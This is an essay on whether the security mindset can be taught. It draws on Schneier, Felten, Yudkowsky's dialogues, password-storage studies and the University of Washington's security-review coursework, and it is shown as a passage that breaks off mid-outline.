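# Whether the security mindset can be taught

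## What the security mindset is and what it would mean to teach it

The security mindset is the habit of noticing, without being prompted, how someone could make a system fail and who might want to. The term comes from computer security and has since been borrowed by researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. People in both fields disagree about whether it can be taught. Some think it is a rare disposition that employers have to find, many teachers think it is a skill built through practice, and others doubt that it is a single thing.

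The best-known description of the security mindset is cryptographer Bruce Schneier's March 2008 essay, *The Security Mindset*. He recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card on which the buyer wrote an address for the company to mail them to. The friend was surprised that ants could travel by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address someone wrote on the card.

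His other example was SmartWater, a liquid that carries a code unique to its owner. People paint it on their valuables so that the police can trace stolen items. When Schneier first wrote about the product, in *Smart Water* (2005), he suggested painting it on somebody else's valuables and then calling the police.

Both products work well for the customer their designers had in mind, who gives her own address and marks her own television. Schneier's definition comes from considering other customers. Engineers think about how to make a thing work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make it fail. He added that good security professionals notice how they might shoplift whenever they walk into a shop, and "can't help it." Because this is involuntary, the mindset is a habit and not just a technique, and that causes most of the difficulty in testing for it.

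Noticing a flaw is also different from knowing how much it matters. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed Schneier's SmartWater remark in *Tagging Technology*, on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. He accepted that the attack was possible but pointed out that the product is still useful. A neighbour's code on a lamp is weak evidence of theft if the neighbour has visited the house, but a stranger's code on an item in a locked safe is much stronger evidence if the stranger has reported such an item stolen. In *SmartWater Works*, published almost three years after his first post, Schneier called his original comment snarky and cited a university study of over 100 criminals, most of whom said that signs advertising SmartWater would deter them. What offenders say they would do is not strong evidence, but the product could be worth buying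 even if Schneier's attack works.

### Failures that somebody chooses

Engineers objected to the 2008 essay within hours. Several of Schneier's readers commented that good engineers think about failure all the time, and one recalled that a book on the subject was required reading in his first year at college. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, gave what seems the right reply. Engineers ask what happens if the sideways force on a building exceeds some limit, or if lightning strikes a power line. Cahalan called these unintelligent failures, while security people worry about failures that an intelligent opponent has arranged. *Schneider on Security* makes the same distinction between attacks and component failures, which have causes such as earthquakes and thunderstorms and occur at rates that nobody controls.

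The idea is older than Schneier's essay. In his 2001 foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier distinguished "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, from "Satan's computer", where a malicious opponent makes them go wrong at the worst possible time. The second phrase comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which collected cases from banking and satellite television. One British bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight while the mainframe was busy. It encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, and the machines held the key and checked the PIN themselves. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the victim's money. Random damage to a card would hardly ever produce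 another customer's valid account number, so testing with worn or faulty cards would not have revealed the flaw.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, put numbers on the difference between random inputs and an opponent's in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, and it receives a billion random inputs a second, the expected wait for a bad one is about 10²²⁹¹ seconds. The universe is only some 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. An opponent who understands the program can instead work backwards from the code to an input that breaks it.

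The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. In the comments on Felten's reply to the ant-farm essay, one engineer said that he models accidental failures as if they were deliberate attacks, because that is the best way to guarantee that a system holds. His job title is no reason to say he lacks the security mindset. He is using adversarial thinking, which means reasoning about what an intelligent opponent would do, and this is the part of the mindset that courses most often try to teach and test.

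### Harmless failures

Misdirected ants do little harm, and Felten used the example to ask why anyone should care about odd behaviour that does no damage, a question the definition leaves open. In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, also for Princeton CITP, he described an interest in such oddities as a hallmark of the mindset, because a clever adversary can often combine several of them into something dangerous. A reader gave a similar example, in which an infamous spammer told reporters that people who disliked his email could just delete it. People responded by ordering paper catalogues in his name from hundreds of websites. Those websites had the same flaw as the ant company, and although each catalogue was harmless, together they overwhelmed him with post.

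In Felten's own case, companies that wanted no replies to their automatic emails often gave a made-up sender address, donotreply@donotreply.com. Then someone registered donotreply.com and began to receive everything sent there. This included bounced messages with the original text attached, among them bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The senders must have known they did not control the domain, and they presumably thought lost replies did not matter.

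They could have avoided the trouble by foreseeing that sensitive mail might arrive at that address, or by refusing to send mail to any domain they did not own. Felten preferred the second approach because it protects even people who are not clever enough to foresee the particular disaster. Yudkowsky made the same point with OpenBSD, a project to build a secure operating system, whose programmers treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. Although a crash may leak nothing, it shows that the programmers have misunderstood some part of their own code, and they cannot tell what else follows from the mistake.

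### Ordinary paranoia and the deep security mindset

Yudkowsky built his account on that preference. He divided the mindset into two skills and said that the division was his own. The easier skill is ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and adding a defence against each. The harder one is the deep security mindset, which means designing a system so that its safety rests on few assumptions, eliminating whole classes of attack.

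His main illustration is the password file. The obvious way for a computer to check passwords is against a file that lists every user's password. An ordinary paranoid sees that an attacker might read the file, so he hides it in a specially protected part of the disk, or encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer still has to recover each password to check it, so the key is on the machine too, and an attacker may be able to trick the machine into recovering passwords for him.

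Adding keys helps less than one would think, because an attacker's chances of finding each one are not independent. Suppose there are seven keys and he has a one-in-ten chance of finding each. If the chances were independent, he would find all seven one time in ten million. But a single bug that lets him read the disk directly gives him all seven, so the true risk is at least the risk of that bug, and every extra piece of code for hiding keys could contain another one.

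The deeper solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and, in practice, very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file gets nothing he can type at the login prompt. The designer no longer has to assume nobody will read the file, though Yudkowsky would still protect it as a second line of defence.

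*Password Security* (Morris and Thompson, 1979) describes an accident on CTSS, an early time-sharing system at MIT. One administrator was editing the password file while another edited the message of the day. A design error swapped their temporary files, and for a while each terminal printed the full list of passwords when a user logged in. Nobody had attacked the system, so a list of imagined attackers would not have helped. Unix, which Morris and Thompson worked on at Bell Laboratories, also began with a file of plain passwords, but its designers then decided that passwords should "not appear in the system at all".

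Hashing alone was not enough, since an attacker with the file can still hash guesses until one matches. Morris and Thompson found that 86 percent of 3,289 real passwords were either very short or in a dictionary or list of names. They slowed the encryption down and added a "salt", a random number joined to each password before encryption, so that an attacker could not test one guess against every user at once. They also wrote that the design came from years of countering actual break-in attempts, which makes it a little harder to draw a sharp line between the two skills. The best example of deep design developed alongside a lot of ordinary patching, and its inventors may have needed that patching to see the deeper answer.

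The distinction is still useful, because finding holes is not enough to make a system secure. *Security Mindset*, an entry by the researcher abramdemski in the Alignment Forum's wiki, observes that a designer could go on finding and patching flaws forever. The designer needs a positive argument for safety, with few assumptions, each of them very certain, and a conclusion that guarantees something worth having. Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a small exercise in writing such an argument. It replaces the hope that nobody can guess the password with two assumptions: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. An attacker would then have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The limit on tries rests on further claims that somebody can check: each connection allows one guess per second, the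 guessing lasts less than a month, and there are fewer than 300,000 connections. Yudkowsky was only guessing that this kind of practice trains the deeper skill, as his character Coral acknowledges.

### Four questions about teaching

"Can the security mindset be taught?" covers at least four questions, and a course could succeed on one and fail on the rest. Schneier speculated that the mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he did not say which of these questions he meant.

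**Does instruction improve the average student's security mindset?** This is the easiest question to test. Researchers would give the same problems to students taking a course and to similar students not taking it, before and after the course, and have graders mark the answers without knowing whose they were. The problem could be a security review, in which students list a product's assets, adversaries, threats, weaknesses and defences in writing. Random assignment matters a good deal because students who sign up for a security course may already think this way. A simple comparison with their classmates would then measure a selection effect, a difference caused by who enrolled rather than by the teaching.

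**Does teaching make people look for flaws unprompted?** Students doing a security review already know that there is something to find. Schneier praised a University of Washington student who noticed that a car dealership had returned her car on the basis of her last name alone, but her course encouraged her to post security reviews to a class blog, so she had a reason to be looking. Prompted noticing means finding flaws when told that an attacker exists, while unprompted noticing means looking for them without being told. A test of unprompted noticing therefore has to hide its purpose.

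Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, ran such a test, though they were not testing a course. They paid 20 computer science students in Bonn to write the registration code for a social network, a job of up to a working day. They told ten to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Seven of the prompted students at least hashed the passwords, and four met the researchers' standard for secure storage. None of the unprompted students did anything to protect the passwords, yet six could explain hashing in some depth when interviewed afterwards. The sample is small, and some students said they would have taken more care in a real company. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), which reviews later work on the same task, reports that freelance developers also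 ignored security unless prompted.

To learn whether a course changes this, researchers would have to give trained and untrained people such a disguised task, away from the classroom and the teacher. Even a questionnaire can reveal the task's purpose. In one of the Bonn pilot runs, some students went back and secured their code after reading the questionnaire.

People can fail such a task for different reasons. *Beyond Abilities* (Perkins, Jay and Tishman, 1993) divides a thinking disposition into ability, inclination and sensitivity to the occasion. The Bonn interviews fit this rather well. One student had never heard of hashing. Another could explain it but said he would have bothered with it only at a security company. A third thought he was just putting information into tables and did not notice that passwords were a special case. A lecture on hashing would help the first student but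 would probably do little for the third.

**Does it carry over to new kinds of system, and does it last?** Psychologists call the first of these transfer. A test of both would use systems that the course never covered and take place months after the last class. A student trained on web applications might be given a hotel's procedure for lost keys. There is some reason to expect that the habit stays narrow, though it comes from one man's description of himself. A reader who answered Schneier's essay had been a test engineer at an electronics plant for 17 years, and said he was professionally paranoid about equipment that breaks down by itself, but not about people who break it on purpose.

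**Can teaching bring an ordinary person to the level of the best?** To find out, researchers would have to follow people who weren't selected for talent through years of serious training, then compare them with leading professionals on hard, unfamiliar problems. For the deep security mindset, those problems must include design. Hashing passwords wouldn't be an adequate test, because it is now a textbook answer and a student who does it shows only that she has read the textbook. A rise in the average can't answer the question, because everyone may improve while the gap stays the same. Biographies of experts can't answer it either, because nobody knows how many others had the same training and never became experts.

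Designs also take a long time to grade, because their flaws can go unnoticed for years. Anderson and Needham describe a protocol for sharing encryption keys that Denning and Sacco published in the early 1980s. Examiners in 1983 would quite likely have given it full marks, but in 1994 Martín Abadi noticed that anyone who received a message under it could impersonate the sender to a third person.

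## The case that it is a rare disposition

The case that the security mindset is a rare disposition relies heavily on one sentence in Schneier's 2008 essay. He had often wondered how much of the mindset was innate, and his impression was that it is "far easier to teach someone domain expertise", such as cryptography, safecracking or document forgery, than to teach the mindset. He also thought that this way of thinking does not come naturally to most people, including engineers.

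Schneier was comparing two kinds of teaching, and something can be much harder to teach than cryptography without being impossible. He evidently did not think the security mindset was impossible to teach. Near the end of the same essay, which was about a University of Washington course that set out to teach it, he wrote that "anyone can exercise his security mindset" by trying to see the world as an attacker does, and he wanted designers to learn it.

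Schneier's later remarks are a little more doubtful. In *So You Want to Be a Security Expert*, Schneier (2012) called the mindset essential for success in the field and added, "I'm not sure it can be taught, but it certainly can be encouraged." The most definite statement is in *Bruce Schneier: The Security Mindset*, which Charles Severance of the University of Michigan wrote from an interview with Schneier around the time of Schneier's 2015 book on surveillance. Severance wrote, in his own words rather than Schneier's, that the mindset "isn't something that can be taught directly", because no textbook has a section of principles that a student could learn and apply. Schneier told him that someone hired to secure a company's private network can easily learn how the network works, while "the hard part is how to think about security". Severance also recommended open-ended challenges and said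 that the mindset takes a long time to develop, so even his version leaves room for indirect teaching.

Schneier's remark that security people "can't help it" describes experts as they are now, so it is very weak evidence of whether the habit is inborn or learned. Long practice makes many skills involuntary. Adults can't help reading a word they see on a sign, for example, even though they learned to read at school.

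In a 2013 essay, Schneier called security training for ordinary computer users a waste of time. He argued that if four-fifths of a company's employees learn not to click on malicious links, the remaining fifth will still let the attacker in, which has little to do with talent. He wanted companies to spend the money on training developers instead, because he thought developers could learn and that raising their average skill would make the whole system safer.

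### Talent and practice in Yudkowsky's dialogues

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in two dialogues from November 2017. The speakers are Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet. In the first dialogue, published by MIRI, Coral warns that the mindset is "not entirely effable". She argues that the Internet would look very different if a handful of platitudes could enable Amber to design secure software. She compares herself to a mathematician explaining why one route to a proof looks more promising than another, since a listener can nod along to the whole explanation without becoming a mathematician.

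A former security consultant who commented on the MIRI dialogue said that his long critique of how websites handle passwords came from intuition and a sense of aesthetics. The attack scenarios in it were true, but he had added them afterwards as rationalisations. If many experts work like this, the reasons they give their students may leave out most of what they do.

Coral claims that people start in very different places and that explanation alone does not close the gap. Some people, she says, pick up programming at five by glancing through a page of BASIC, while others struggle with simple Python at twenty-five. She says she is not talking about "untrainable genius". The five-year-old will still become far better with practice, and a few platitudes may help the twenty-five-year-old struggle a little less.

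She thinks adversarial thinking is the easier part to teach, yet many people can't master even that. Her example is an amateur who invents a cipher called Fast XOR. He picks a password, repeats it until it is as long as the data, and combines the two bit by bit. The cipher is easy to break, because anyone who can guess a stretch of the original text as long as the password can work it out. When somebody asks the inventor what could go wrong, he answers that the encryption is so strong that a user who lost the password might never recover the data. He is trying to answer the question, but he can't take the point of view of someone who wants the cipher to break.

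Amber asks whether such people can't do it or won't. Coral isn't sure. It has sometimes seemed to her that some people simply can't take a certain qualitative step, but she allows that they may have the necessary wiring and an "instinctive political off-switch" that stops them using it, or that they may be afraid to let go of their mental anchors. A teacher might do quite a lot about fear but can do nothing about missing wiring, and Coral admits that the two look the same from outside.

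She considers the deep security mindset even rarer. She says many people will prove unable to think that way, possibly including Amber. She bases this on her experience with other skills that require people to examine their own reasoning, but gives no examples of those skills or of anyone who tried to learn them.

Coral is more persuasive on why people with only ordinary paranoia overrate themselves. They work hard, writing one clever check after another to deal with bad passwords. Each check stops an attack they had imagined, which gives them a satisfying sense of fighting the problem. Their list of attacks looks complete to them because they can't see the ones they never imagined. Coral mentions Mad-Eye Moody from the Harry Potter books, who owns a room full of devices for detecting dark magic and still ends up locked in a trunk while an impostor takes his place. She asks ordinary paranoids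 only to learn the standard deep ideas, accept that better ones exist, and consult a professional and listen to the answer.

Coral warns that some readers will underrate themselves and never develop an ability they have, so she advises anyone who can feel the difference between a deep idea and a shallow one to sometimes try to produce deep ones. When Amber fails at the exercise of writing down a safety argument, Coral tells her that she isn't good enough yet. "Maybe not ever, but that isn't known," she adds, and Amber should not assume it from one failure. Yudkowsky ends the dialogue in his own voice, hoping that the exercise will help people who already have good ordinary paranoia and "some fairly mysterious innate talents". By 2022 he was writing that he did not know how to train a closely related ability into alignment researchers.

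### Why a novel system is different

Designers have less need of the deeper skill when they can copy existing defences. Most programmers who hash passwords did not invent hashing, and don't need to. In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral says that a smart ordinary paranoid building a very simple system connected to the Internet could look up the usual defences, use software that professionals have already checked, and "not do too horribly". But someone building a complicated system of a new kind has to invent the best practices, and ordinary paranoia is not enough for that.

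Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. She worries that somebody will trick the drones into handing over money. Mr. Topaz, who heads the project, replies that of course nobody is going to program them to give money to just anyone. Coral concludes that Topaz is imagining his system working as he intends, and says that a person who doesn't show even ordinary paranoia without prompting "cannot do security, period". She allows that he may be brilliant in other respects, because she regards the security mindset as separate from both general intelligence and programming ability. If the three went together, she says, the Internet would be far more secure.

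Amber would like Coral to give Topaz a few tips anyway. Coral replies that we should suppose the odds against a secure drone are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold. The odds against are then 200,000 to 1, and the probability of success has risen from about 0.0001 percent to about 0.0005 percent. For a project that starts with a 15 percent chance, the same improvement would raise the probability to about 47 percent. So a little teaching could help a nearly competent person a lot and do almost nothing for Topaz. The numbers are invented, and the two sides disagree about whether real beginners are as far from competence as Topaz.

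An adviser wouldn't solve the problem either. Coral wants experienced security professionals working full time with high authority, one of them a cofounder, because an outsider has to win an argument for every inconvenient request. The company may also struggle to recognise the right people. Coral borrows an idea from the investor Paul Graham that people with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack it and so can't tell which designers have it. She fears that an ordinary paranoid trying to hire someone with the deep security mindset will likewise end up with somebody who looks sober and talks a lot about risk.

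If Coral is right, most employers can't recognise the security mindset, which is a problem for anyone who thinks its rarity is a reason to stop teaching and start recruiting. A commenter on the second dialogue described a solution that depends on learning. A medical equipment company made one of its own development managers its chief of security, sent him to training courses and hacker conferences, and let him hire consultants for its projects. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and hire good people. The commenter knew of another large company where the security staff also learned the trade but eventually left, fed up with having no influence. Both stories are second-hand, and the manager may already have had unusual talent. Still, he seems to have learned to recognise good security work, which Coral had worried that people like him would be unable to do.

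### The argument as three premises

Put together, the case for a rare disposition rests on three observations:

1. Systems are still insecure after decades of freely available advice.
2. People who are good at this often showed the habit early, before anyone taught them.
3. Checklists and principles cover known flaws, and fail on problems of a new kind.

If all three are true, then instruction probably doesn't supply what separates the best security thinkers from everyone else. Someone who holds this view can still accept that courses teach facts and even raise the average student's performance. The claim is about how far an ordinary person can go in unprompted noticing and deep design.

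**Persistent insecurity.** Coral's favourite evidence is the login page that demands a capital letter, a number and a punctuation mark, and so accepts "Password1!" but rejects a longer and much stronger string of ordinary words. She concludes that nobody near the chief executive had both the knowledge and the status to object. John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security class, gave a more mundane explanation in his comment on the MIRI dialogue. He argued that checking for a punctuation mark is much easier than measuring how hard a password is to guess, that the rule is there for customers who would otherwise type "password", and that the programmer's aim is to finish the feature and perhaps cover himself.

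Maxwell had also seen security fail from the inside. He joined one company just after it suffered a major breach of user data. It paid expensive consultants to review its code but hired no security team, held no regular seminars for its engineers, and did not take a basic step that would have prevented the same vulnerability from recurring. At another company, an attack succeeded because an engineer had used the standard print function on a web page instead of the special version that makes user input safe. Searching the code for the standard function would have found the mistake. Neither fix required a rare kind of mind. Maxwell blamed incentives, since nobody gets promoted for silently preventing an attack or, probably, fired for allowing one.

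Other commenters described flaws that people had noticed but not fixed. One of Schneier's readers had worked for a company that controlled the heating of public buildings, and found that anyone could phone its computer and connect without a password. He told his boss that a stranger could disable the alarms on a school boiler and blow up the school. Nothing changed until the film *WarGames* came out, when the boss introduced a new procedure. The former consultant who criticised password logins pointed out that cryptographers already know how a user can prove she has the right password without revealing it to the website, but that almost no websites use the method. A commenter on the second dialogue, who had worked on fraud prevention for banks, asked whether the banks were making a mistake at all, since fraud costs them a tiny fraction of their annual spending.

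So the first premise is true but barely supports the argument. We would expect insecure products if the mindset were rare and unteachable, but equally if many people could learn it and few companies had a reason to pay for it. A better test would look only at builders with a lot to lose. The British bank with the insecure cash machines stood to lose money, and its designers still missed the flaw, which incentives can't easily explain. But this shows only that those designers lacked the habit at the time, and they may never have been trained in it.

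The evidence for the second premise, that the disposition appears early, is mostly people's memories of themselves. The reader who worried about the boilers recalled that at 15, in his first attempt at programming, he altered a game on a computer shared by all the schools in his state. His version, which nobody had assigned as an exercise, displayed a fake disconnection and a false login screen, then saved the names and passwords people typed.

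Khovanova (2010), in *One-Way Functions*, told a similar story about a child. For fifteen years she had taught with a toy cipher in which Alice and Bob own the same telephone directory. To encrypt a letter, Alice finds someone whose surname begins with it and sends that person's number. This is quick because the directory is sorted by surname, but to decrypt each number Bob has to search the whole book. An eighth-grade pupil said that if they were Bob, they would just call the numbers and ask people for their last names. This had never occurred to Khovanova, who is very shy and would never call a stranger. She concluded that her personality had affected her mathematical inventiveness. Schneier (2013) shared the story in *Nice Security Mindset Example*.

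The story is weak evidence. Khovanova did not say what the pupil had read or practised before, so the idea could have come from a gift, from a habit of playing with puzzles, or from being comfortable phoning people. She had used the example for fifteen years, but we can't tell from one good answer in that time how rare such answers are, since other pupils may have thought of it and kept quiet. The lesson was also about codes that are hard to reverse, which is a strong hint to look for a way of reversing them. Bob is the intended reader of the message, so the pupil may have been looking for a quicker way to do his job, with no attacker in mind, although an eavesdropper could use the same trick. The trick might also fail. One of Khovanova's readers thought that many people would refuse to answer or give a false name.

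She says shyness kept her from searching in one direction. Shyness is a matter of temperament, but it did not stop her from seeing the point as soon as a pupil made it.

Early skill can come from early practice. A boy who has a terminal at 15 and enjoys causing trouble will put in hundreds of hours before he meets a teacher of computer security, so his skill will look like natural talent. To separate talent from practice, researchers would have to test children before they had done much programming or mischief and follow them for years, including those who didn't go into security.

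**Checklists and new problems.** The third premise is the best of the three. A checklist records flaws already found, so it can't include a kind that nobody has thought of. But Maxwell thought Coral was too quick to dismiss general principles as platitudes. His class had taught several, including "least privilege", which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. He suggested collecting such principles with examples of each, and adding a new one whenever an attack turned up that none of them covered. He suspected that professionals do much the same without noticing, by seeing a lot of flaws and absorbing the patterns.

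If he is right, a list fails on a new problem because it is a poor substitute for having seen many cases, and teachers can supply cases. The failure of one teaching method doesn't show that every method fails. Experts don't always succeed where checklists fail, either. Coral concedes that people with the mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems, and the field's experts missed the flaw in Denning and Sacco's protocol for more than a decade.

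### How much evidence Yudkowsky offered

Maxwell complained more broadly that the dialogues presented the mindset as innate on thin evidence, and that this could discourage readers who wanted to improve. The most compelling evidence he found in the first dialogue was the quotation from Schneier about domain expertise. But as far as Maxwell could tell, Schneier mostly taught classes in government and law, so he might not have had much experience trying to teach the mindset. Yudkowsky also ends the quotation just before Schneier discusses the Washington course.

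The charge is largely fair. Coral has other arguments, but the one about the state of the Internet has the weakness already described, and the rest are analogies or appeals to her experience, which is hard to check because she is a fictional character. A reader who had discussed the second dialogue with Yudkowsky before he published it defended him, but agreed that he had not given much evidence that the mindset is often untrainable. The reader thought Yudkowsky meant to draw attention to a hypothesis and report what he currently believed, without defending it in detail.

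Maxwell's own counter-evidence is not strong either. The exam scores in his class had a single peak, and he would have expected two if students either had the ability or lacked it. But two equally large groups with the same bell-shaped spread of scores produce two peaks only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If only one student in fifty had the disposition, the second group would be a couple of students near the top, too few to form a visible peak. The class had also spent much of its time on specific technical flaws, which a diligent student can learn without having the habit of looking for them. And a trait such as great height can be rare without dividing people into two groups. At most, the scores are weak evidence against a sharp line between those who have the mindset and those who don't.

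### A temperament that classrooms discourage

In her *New York Times* article *How Do You Get Students to Think Like Criminals?*, Josephine Wolff (2018) agreed with Schneier that the mindset is hard to teach, but gave a different reason. Wolff, who was then teaching in the computing security programme at the Rochester Institute of Technology, thought that teachers could convey some of the necessary skills with checklists of likely weaknesses and tools for finding them. But the best attackers find weaknesses that nobody has thought of before, and she attributed this to disruptive, rebellious instincts. A college course has clear objectives, fixed schedules and a detailed marking scheme. The students who do well in one are mostly good at meeting expectations, and it is hard for a teacher to reward a student for subverting them. Maxwell had similarly guessed that impudence is hard to teach because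 of the relationship between teacher and student.

Wolff's argument could explain why courses fail without assuming anything about innate ability. If she is right, ordinary students could have the necessary instincts, or be able to develop them, and a conventional course would still produce graduates who wait for instructions. She noted that nearly every cybersecurity professional over 30 had no degree in the subject, and several had no degree at all. Most people of that age could hardly have taken a cybersecurity degree, because such degrees were very new (her own institute had introduced its bachelor's only in 2007). Their lack of degrees is therefore weak evidence for the disposition view, although it also fits people who were born with the knack and needed no course.

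She did know of teachers who had tried to reward the opposite temperament. Gregory Conti and James Caroland set an exam that students could pass only by cheating, and told them that anyone caught would fail. All 20 students cheated successfully. This counts against the idea that few people can think like an adversary at all. But these students had enrolled in a government course on cyber warfare and had their teachers' permission to cheat, so the exam didn't test whether they would notice such opportunities unprompted.

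Wolff's graduates often told her institute's staff that they had learned more from security clubs and competitions than from their coursework. Clubs may develop the mindset better than lectures do, because members spend their evenings breaking things without being graded. Or the students who joined may already have had the mindset.

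## The case that it is a skill learned by practice

Tadayoshi Kohno taught the University of Washington course that Schneier praised in 2008. He agreed with Schneier that the security mindset doesn't come naturally to most people, but he thought students could develop it with practice. In *How to think like a security professional* (2007), an early post on the class blog, he asked students to imagine an advertisement for a new product, the Miracle Foo. Some people's first reaction is that they can't wait to use it, while others wonder how somebody might subvert it. Kohno told the second group that they probably had the mindset already, or at least the makings of it. He promised everyone else that after keeping the blog, they would never again see an advertisement without wondering what an adversary might do.

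This promise is about noticing flaws without being prompted, since advertisements don't come with an instruction to look for them. Kohno wanted to teach this because he expected some of the technology he taught to be out of date in ten years, while a way of thinking would last. He also reasoned that a graduate who notices a problem she can't fix can still ask someone else for help.

### From the class blog to the homework sheet

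The main exercise in Kohno's course, CSE 484, is the security review, which slightly predates the blog. In spring 2007, students reviewed a future gaming device that would read the player's brain waves, according to the University of Washington's *Example Security Review #4*. In winter 2008, each student had to post a story or comment on the blog every week. The University of Washington's *UW Computer Security Research and Course Blog* (2007) includes reviews of urban chicken coops, online tax returns and Hollywood awards ceremonies. Blog posts counted for 10 percent of the grade in 2008 and 15 percent in 2009, according to the university's course pages for those years.

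The class later moved to a forum because the blog had not produced enough discussion. The University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2013) compares the assignment to learning French by moving to France. The teachers wanted students to start thinking about security while walking the dog or eating breakfast. Each student had to submit a review and a short article explaining why a recent event had happened and what might have prevented it. Students had to repeat the assignment later in the term.

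The teachers also encouraged students to look beyond computers. The University of Washington's *CSE 484 In-Class Worksheet #1* (2018) had them pick any system, such as the rules of etiquette, the lock on a door or the process for getting a passport.

By 2025 the review had become nine one-point questions in the University of Washington's *CSE 484 / M584 Homework 1*. Students worked alone and handed in their answers privately. The homework still included the comparison with moving to France, although that comparison suits a weekly blog better than a single assignment.

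### One review, step by step

In the University of Washington's *Security Review* (2008), the student describes collecting a car that her husband had left at a Toyota dealership for repair one afternoon in March 2008. When she walked over to get it, she found that she had left her purse at home, but decided to try anyway. She gave her last name to the attendant, who typed it in, found the service number and called for the car. The warranty covered the repair, so she drove away without paying. The car was in her husband's name alone, and the attendant had no way of recognising her.

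A review of this dealership using the nine questions from 2025 could go as follows. Some of the strong answers come from the student's post, and the rest are invented.

1. **Summary and assumptions.** "The dealership repairs cars and returns them to customers" is a weak answer, because it skips the step that matters. A strong one describes how the attendant uses a name to find the car and then hands over the keys. It also admits an assumption, which is that other attendants do the same. The student had tried it only once.

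2. **Two people who benefit when the system works as intended.** It is weak to write that customers find it convenient. A stronger answer is that a customer who has forgotten her purse can still get her car before closing time, and that the attendant can deal with a queue quickly. These details matter later, because a defence that removes the benefits will be unpopular.

3. **Two people who may suffer harm when it works as intended.** "The owner, if someone steals the car" describes an attack, so it belongs under question 5. A better answer is a woman who has separated from her husband but still shares his surname. The dealership is happy to give cars to customers' relatives, so it will give him hers. Another is the attendant, who has to decide whom to trust and has no rule to point to if she gets it wrong.

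4. **Two assets, with a security goal for each.** A weak answer is "the car, which should be safe". A strong one says that only the owner, or someone she has sent, should be able to drive the car away. The second asset could be the papers and garage remote inside it. Nobody else should get hold of those, because they could help a burglar enter the owner's house even if the police found the car that evening.

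5. **Two threats, with an adversary for each.** "A criminal could take the car" is too vague to be useful. The student imagined someone riding in the dealership's shuttle van with the morning's customers. He introduces himself under a false name, and another passenger tells him hers. In the afternoon he collects her car before she arrives. The second adversary could be the separated husband, who doesn't need to find out the name.

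6. **Two potential weaknesses.** A weak answer repeats the threat: "someone could pretend to be the customer." A strong answer explains why that would work. The dealership uses the surname both to find the car and to prove the right to take it, although customers say their surnames aloud at the counter. Also, nothing connects the person who brings the car in with the person who takes it away, much as nothing connected the PIN to the account number on the British bank's cards.

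7. **Defences.** The obvious answer is to ask for identification. That would make things harder for the thief from the shuttle, but it would have sent the student home without her car, and the separated husband has a driving licence with the right surname on it. It would be better for the attendant to phone the number that the customer left in the morning before giving the keys to anyone else. The call takes a minute and works against both adversaries. Existing defences count too, and the student listed video cameras and police checks on number plates.

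8. **Risk.** "Very serious" is weak because it gives no reasons. The student argued that the owner would soon discover the theft, that cameras might have recorded the thief, and that some states impose up to 20 years in prison for a first offence. She cited figures of 1.3 million cars stolen in the United States each year, with two-thirds recovered. A stronger answer would add that this leaves over 400,000 cars a year unrecovered. It would also notice that these deterrents mean little to a husband whose name is on the title, since the police may not treat him as a thief at all.

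9. **Conclusions.** A weak review ends by saying that companies should take security more seriously. The student concluded that the dealership did not need to change its policy, because detection and punishment would deter most thieves. That is a reasonable judgement about thieves, and it is the kind of weighing that Felten did with SmartWater. The best answers would also consider how the system might evolve. *Unexpected Connections*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON 33, described flaws in a carmaker's dealer software that let an attacker start a car knowing only someone's name. He would not have to show his face at a counter, so several of the student's deterrents would no longer apply.

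The order of the questions helps. Somebody who goes straight from "it could be stolen" to "ask for identification" will probably never think of the husband. In this example, the reviewer thought of him under question 3, before starting to look for attackers. Question 3 is fairly new. The security review in the 2021 version of the University of Washington's *CSE 484 / 584M* did not include it, though a separate ethics exercise had students consider who might be harmed.

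But each question is worth only one point, so the marks can hardly distinguish an adequate review from an excellent one. The questions also don't test whether a student would have looked for flaws unasked, because each one prompts the student to look.

### Knowing when to look

Kohno and Johnson argued in *Science Fiction Prototyping and Security Education* (2011) that a student may know exactly how to defend against a threat that somebody else has identified and still not know to look for threats in the first place. They also argued that threat modeling, a systematic procedure for listing who might attack a system, how, and with what effect, helps only people who already know to use it. The Bonn students who could explain hashing but didn't use it were in much the same position.

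Kohno and Johnson therefore wanted students to develop a "predisposition" to consider how a technology would fit into people's lives, which would give them a better sense of when it needed security. In choosing that word, they conceded part of the case against them, that disposition matters and not just technique, but they thought people could acquire the disposition.

Their method came from Brian David Johnson, who worked at Intel and used science fiction to help engineers think about future products. In early 2010, groups of students each picked an emerging technology that somebody might want to attack and outlined a story about it. One of the teachers' examples was a wireless monitor that lets parents follow a diabetic child's glucose level over the Internet. The teachers asked what would happen if a parent was controlling or abusive, or if the child wanted to sneak a cookie.

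The outline had five parts, and the cookie is enough to fill them:

- Act I introduces the family and explains the monitor.
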